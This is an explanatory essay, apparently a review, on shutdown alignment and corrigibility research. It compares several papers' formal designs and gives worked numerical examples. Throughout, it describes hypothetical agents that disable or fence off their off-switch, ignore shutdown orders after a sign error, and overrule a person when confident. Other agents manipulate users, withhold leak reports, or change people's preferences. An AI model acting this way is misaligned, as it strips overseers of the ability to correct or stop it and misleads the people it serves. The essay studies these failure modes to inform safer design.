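Shutdown alignment doesn't guarantee control. In the paper's running example, a chatbot's user may or may not want to go on talking. One policy manipulates the user, works out what they really want, and then does the opposite of what they say. This policy is shutdown aligned because it shuts down exactly when it should. But if the user changes and simply wants the chatbot to obey, the same policy gives that user a utility of −1, while shutting down would have given 0.

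This user has lost what Alexander Turner calls *non-obstruction*, which he suggested as the underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems. An agent is non-obstructive for a given change in people's goals if, when they act on the new goals, it still leaves them at least as well off as shutting it down would. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is non-obstructive for every such change if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The theorem covers only changes that leave people as watchful as they were, since a button can't be expected to help people who have stopped paying attention.

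That equivalence leaves out caution. The heating agent passes the non-obstruction test because leaving it running in January is better than shutting it down. Non-obstruction therefore protects people's ability to redirect an agent from now on, but an agent can pass the test despite the position it has already put them in.

The gap between the two kinds of agent narrows when the agent is unsure what people want. If it is cautious, has real control over its own shutdown, doesn't shut down indiscriminately, and can't rule out that the person would prefer it to stop, it can be shutdown aligned only by letting the person decide and doing as they say.

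### Why indifference needs watchful people

The proof that the compensated agent from 2015 is safe assumes that the agent's best plans keep people vigilant and leave it able to obey. The proof also requires two other assumptions.

The theorem assumes that every plan leaves some chance of the button being pressed, because the compensation formula averages over the cases in which it is pressed. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a fence that makes pressing the button impossible.

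The result must also assume caution, meaning that shutting the agent down does not leave people below 0, whatever it has done beforehand. Nothing in the agent's goal ensures this. The agent plans for the cases where nobody presses the button, so it loses nothing by scrapping the town's boilers, which harms people only if somebody stops it. Even with all four assumptions, Carey and Everitt get only a weak form of the result, in which the agent obeys the requests that its plan leads people to make. It might ignore a request made at an hour when its plan never leads people to make one.

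Replacing the condition with an intervention helps because the agent then prepares for shutdown. It is therefore enough that some obedient plan exists, and the agent also obeys unexpected requests. But the proof still assumes vigilance and caution, and the earlier example in which the compensated agent manipulates a human is also a counterexample to this version.

Carey and Everitt therefore propose treating the three conditions as constraints. The agent looks for the highest-scoring plan that satisfies all three. In the factory, this rules out the plain fence, whatever its score, and the agent chooses the gate, which scores 94, over the open site, which scores 70.

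Vigilance and caution are difficult to specify because they refer to people's true utility. If designers could write that down, they could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need of a button. The paper suggests approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the overseer, training the agent to explain its plans, and penalising effects that are large or hard to reverse. It also requires vigilance to hold with probability 1, because any lapse leaves some possible world in which people lose control and suffer as a result. No real plan can guarantee this, since a manager can always fall asleep or misread a dial. Once designers accept a 0.1% chance of a lapse, they have to decide how much access the agent may trade away within that margin.

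### Five values in order

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate scores instead of constraints, and weights them so heavily that the order matters more than the amounts:

1. Deference. The agent gets +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without approval or for switching itself off.
2. Switch access. It loses points if its action changes the chance that an order to switch off would work.
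3. Truthfulness. It gets +1 if everything it tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact. It loses points for changing a range of side measures, such as whether the power stays on.
5. The task itself, with a score that can't go above B or below −B.

Despite its name, the second score measures only whether the agent would shut down if a person replied "off". With a fence in place, the answer is still yes, because the reply would work if somebody could give it. The fourth score covers people's ability to give it. One side measure suggested in the published version of the paper (2026) is the highest chance that anything outside the agent could bring about a shutdown within a set number of steps.

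The fence calculation can now be repeated. Suppose the agent uses ten side measures, and a plain fence lowers that one from 1 to 0 without changing the others. The average change is 0.1, so the penalty for building the fence is 0.1 times the weight on low impact. If the task score runs from −100 to 100 and has a weight of 1, no action can gain more than 200 points. A weight above 2,000 therefore makes the penalty larger than the gain from any such fence. The fence in the factory gains only 25 points, so a weight above 250 would be enough there.

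This works because the task score has limits. With no upper limit, some run would be valuable enough to outweigh the penalty for the fence. The proof also needs a smallest possible penalty, because otherwise the agent could reduce access by a thousandth at a time. Nayebi suggests rounding every small impact up to a fixed minimum.

The access score penalises any change from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. If a corroded switch has a 20% chance of working and the agent repairs it, the score falls by 0.8. If people already can't reach the switch, there is no access to lose and therefore no penalty. Nayebi intends this, because an agent that tried to maximise access might accumulate power to protect it. But the score conflicts with the 2015 paper's demand for repair, because it gives the agent a reason to leave a corroded switch as it is.

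### What the ranking guarantees

For a single round, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch as it was, tells the truth, has as little impact as possible, and only then pursues the task. The proof takes any policy that sometimes acts without approval and compares it to the same policy changed to wait. If the weights are far enough apart, waiting always scores higher. This holds even if the person is poorly informed or makes mistakes.

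However, part of the result comes from how the game is set up. The agent has three moves: act and disable the switch, wait, or turn itself off. Waiting never damages the switch, so an agent that waits preserves people's access to it by definition. The single-round game has no move in which the agent waits for approval while blocking people from the switch.

The guarantee also doesn't make the agent useful or harmless by itself. In one of the paper's examples, acting is worth −2 to people, shutdown is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The agent waits, tells the truth, receives approval and takes the harmful action. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi has to bring back vigilance and caution as assumptions about the overseer and the situation.

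Another theorem shows that if the agent estimates its scores with a small error and plans slightly badly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the total error. But the weights multiply errors too. If the agent misjudges deference by 0.01 on its scale from −1 to 1, and the smallest low-impact penalty is 0.1, the theorem can't guarantee that the chance of a violation is below 40%, however large the weights are, though the true chance may be much lower.

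The results for longer runs are weaker still, and they require a very impatient agent. In the best case, the proof works directly only if each step counts for less than a third as much as the one before, so the tenth step after this one counts for less than 1/59,000 as much as the present one. If the agent is more patient, designers have to clip the rewards. At the one-third limit, the bound on violations grows by a factor of about 29,500 over ten rounds. The guarantee of overall benefit requires the worst safe round to be worth at least B, which is also the maximum. Every safe round would therefore have to be perfect, and even then the theorem allows no error.

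Successors inherit the five values because the designers stipulate that they do. Nayebi proves that if an attacker rewrites those values, no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. In the 2025 version, Nayebi called the framework implementable and proposed ways to measure each score in a language model. Nayebi also acknowledged that the honesty and impact measures worked for chat-length interactions and needed more data for agents that run for hours. In the 2026 version, Nayebi says that the results aren't a ready-made solution for current language models.

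### An agent that doesn't know what people want

In all of these designs, access is something designers add to the task. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues (2017) try to make it follow from the task itself. Their robot aims only to maximise a person's utility, but it doesn't know exactly what that utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide.

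Suppose the factory agent could start a new production line. It assigns a 70% chance to the line being worth 50 to people and a 30% chance to it being worth −60, perhaps because of the smell. People know which value is correct.

- Start the line at once: 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 60 = 17
- Switch off: 0
- Propose it and wait: 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 0 = 35

The agent waits, and would give up to 18 points to keep the switch usable, so it would replace a corroded contact or give up one unit for a gate. It would have no reason to fence out people who cut the power for good reasons, because they would save it from a loss of 60.

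The general proof is the same as the proof that free information never hurts someone who uses it well. A rational person stops the action only when it is bad for them, so the value of waiting is the action's average utility with every negative value replaced by 0. This is at least as high as the value of acting or switching off.

The agent has a reason to keep the switch only if a press carries information about what people want. If the switch went off at random 30% of the time, for example because of lightning, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 17 = 11.9, and the agent would do better to disable it. An agent already certain of what people want also has no use for the switch, unless people never make mistakes. Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that knows nothing about people's preferences can't find anything worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell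 and colleagues find that this problem gets worse as the agent has more actions to choose from.

They also point out that the model is limited because the switch is the agent's only way to learn. If the factory agent could find out what people think of the line just as reliably from a survey, it would expect 35 even without the switch, so giving up one unit for a gate would no longer be worthwhile.

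A later paper, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), drops the assumption that the person knows everything relevant. It proves that an agent may disable its switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if each of them can see things that the other can't. For example, an agent that has read a pressure gauge may know an action is safe but expect a rational person who hasn't read the gauge to refuse. According to Nayebi, the paper also shows that giving the person more information can make the agent less willing to wait for the person's decision.

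### When the error is in the agent's idea of value

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that the argument works only if the designers have described the agent's uncertainty correctly. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns people's preferences while trying to satisfy them. It is the general setting of the Off-Switch Game.

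In the paper's main example, one action is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half, and a safe alternative is worth 1 to everyone. The agent knows these odds and can learn which kind of person it is dealing with. But with probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent believes that the people who would lose 50 would gain 54. An agent with this error is still uncertain which kind of person it is dealing with, but it has no reason to find out, because the action looks better than the alternative either way. It therefore ignores the person's orders, including an order to shut down. In 5% of all cases, the agent has the error and the person loses 50. These cases subtract 2.5 from the average, more than the other cases can add.

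If designers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown orders, people can again get a positive average, 0.9, by ordering the safe action and then ordering a shutdown if the agent takes the other action. But if the faulty agent can avoid the situation in which people can order a shutdown, it does. Rewarding or compensating it for shutting down brings back the problems of the earlier designs.

Carey adds an example of an agent that checks its own understanding by predicting what people will order it to do, and trusts itself only if it predicts well. If it mistakes two different actions for the same one, it will predict people's orders perfectly but carry out the wrong action every time. If the right action was shutting down, the agent will have learned from its perfect predictions to ignore the shutdown button permanently.

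Carey therefore recommends a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. Engineers should be able to verify the module's code, and the agent should have a slight reason to keep the module even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

### When the agent thinks it has misheard

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth shows that an agent may overrule people without any programming error. An assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it outright is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, since Alice will refuse in the 10% of cases where she would dislike it. So Rob asks, but asking is worth only half a point more than booking outright.

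Now suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability e, because the line is bad, or she is being polite, or she doesn't know her own mind. Asking is then worth:

0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 + 0.1 × e × (−5) = 40.5 − 41e

If e is above about 1.2%, Rob books without asking. The factory agent with the smelly production line is much less confident. Its value for waiting falls to 35 − 53e, so it would keep asking unless it expected to be misled about a third of the time. So the danger comes from confident agents, and agents usually become more confident as they keep learning.

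Rob would still be happy to hear Alice's answer, but he won't commit to following it. The original game treats learning her answer and deferring to it as the same thing, because an agent that trusts the answer completely would act on it anyway.

Neth accepts that Rob's overruling a mistaken refusal for Alice's good looks reasonable if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the designers made Rob uncertain about what people want because they couldn't write it down, and specifying the right initial beliefs about it is presumably just as hard. I think this is the more damaging of the two objections because it applies to an agent that works exactly as intended.

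For some agents, even free information isn't always worth having. An agent may avoid evidence that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst case or isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth thinks capable agents should have some doubt about their own updating, because exact updating is too hard to compute in general. A proof that covers only ideal agents may not apply to real ones, but extending it to all plausible agents may leave it showing very little.

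### Who may press

A working gate raises the question of whom to let through. The three designs answer it quite differently.

Carey and Everitt model a single person, and say that an agent is instructable only relative to a particular person. Designers have to choose that person, or a procedure such as a vote. If a saboteur presses the button every day, the agent stops every day, and caution ensures that people are on average no worse off than the neutral level. So letting everyone press is safe in this model, but it may not be practical. With a hundred visitors a day, each with a 1% chance of pressing on a whim, the factory would stop on 63% of days.

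The side measure in Nayebi is the highest chance that anything in the environment, person or not, could shut the agent down. An agent could therefore lock out the manager without changing the measure if it left a security contractor beside the switch. A loose branch that could fall on the switch might keep the measure nearly as high. Designers could restrict the measure to a list of people, but the agent would then have no reason to keep the gate open for anyone else, such as a neighbour who has noticed the leak.

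In the Off-Switch Game, the agent should let a person switch it off if that person's press of the button is good evidence about people's utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which shouldn't offer the child a big red button. This is a sensible way to tell a manager's press from one by a vandal or a falling branch, but it lets the agent decide whose press counts. If the agent comes to believe that alarmed adults understand the factory about as well as the toddler understands traffic, it would have the same reason to take the button away from them.

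### Steering the person who presses

An agent can leave its shutdown switch within people's reach, obey every press and still influence what people want to use the switch for. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their own definition allows this. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Letting the agent run is better for people than stopping it, so a vigilant person needn't object.

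They claim that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. That seems too strong, because under the definition, whether people decide well depends on the information they have. Suppose a run has a 0.9 probability of being worth 10 to people and a 0.1 probability of causing a leak, which makes it worth −50. If the agent reports leaks, people stop those runs and average 9. If it reports nothing, an average run is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so a person who knows the odds but can't detect a leak is right not to stop it. The agent satisfies all three conditions whether or not it reports leaks. An agent that cares only about output prefers to report nothing, because then nobody stops it.

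The truthfulness score in the five-value design rules out lies but lets the agent choose which truths to tell. In the proof, when the higher-ranked scores are equal, the agent picks the true message that leads to the best result on its task, given how the person will respond. It could report that output is up and no alarm has sounded, and leave out that the level in the tank has been falling since noon. Nayebi relies on the low-impact score to block misleading truths that lead to something irreversible. That score can block this message only if someone included the river among the side measures.

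An agent that tries to satisfy people's preferences can do so by changing them. In the production-line example, suppose it could spend 5 points persuading everyone to enjoy the smell. If its goal is to satisfy the preferences people end up with, the line is worth 50 to everybody and the plan is worth 50 − 5 = 45, compared with 35 for waiting. If its goal is to satisfy the preferences they started with, the plan is worth only 17 − 5 = 12. Neth warns of this incentive and notes that the argument for deference assumes that learning about someone's preferences doesn't change those preferences.

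Even an agent that serves people's original preferences may manipulate them. Carey and Everitt describe an operator who wants one of three things and reports it honestly unless the agent interferes, which shifts the report by one. An agent that knows this can interfere, undo the shift and deliver what the operator wanted, and in the example it scores higher than an honest agent. But if the operator reacts to interference in a way the agent doesn't expect, the agent delivers the wrong thing and its average score falls to −2/3. An agent that leaves the operator alone and does as it is told scores 2/3 in both cases.
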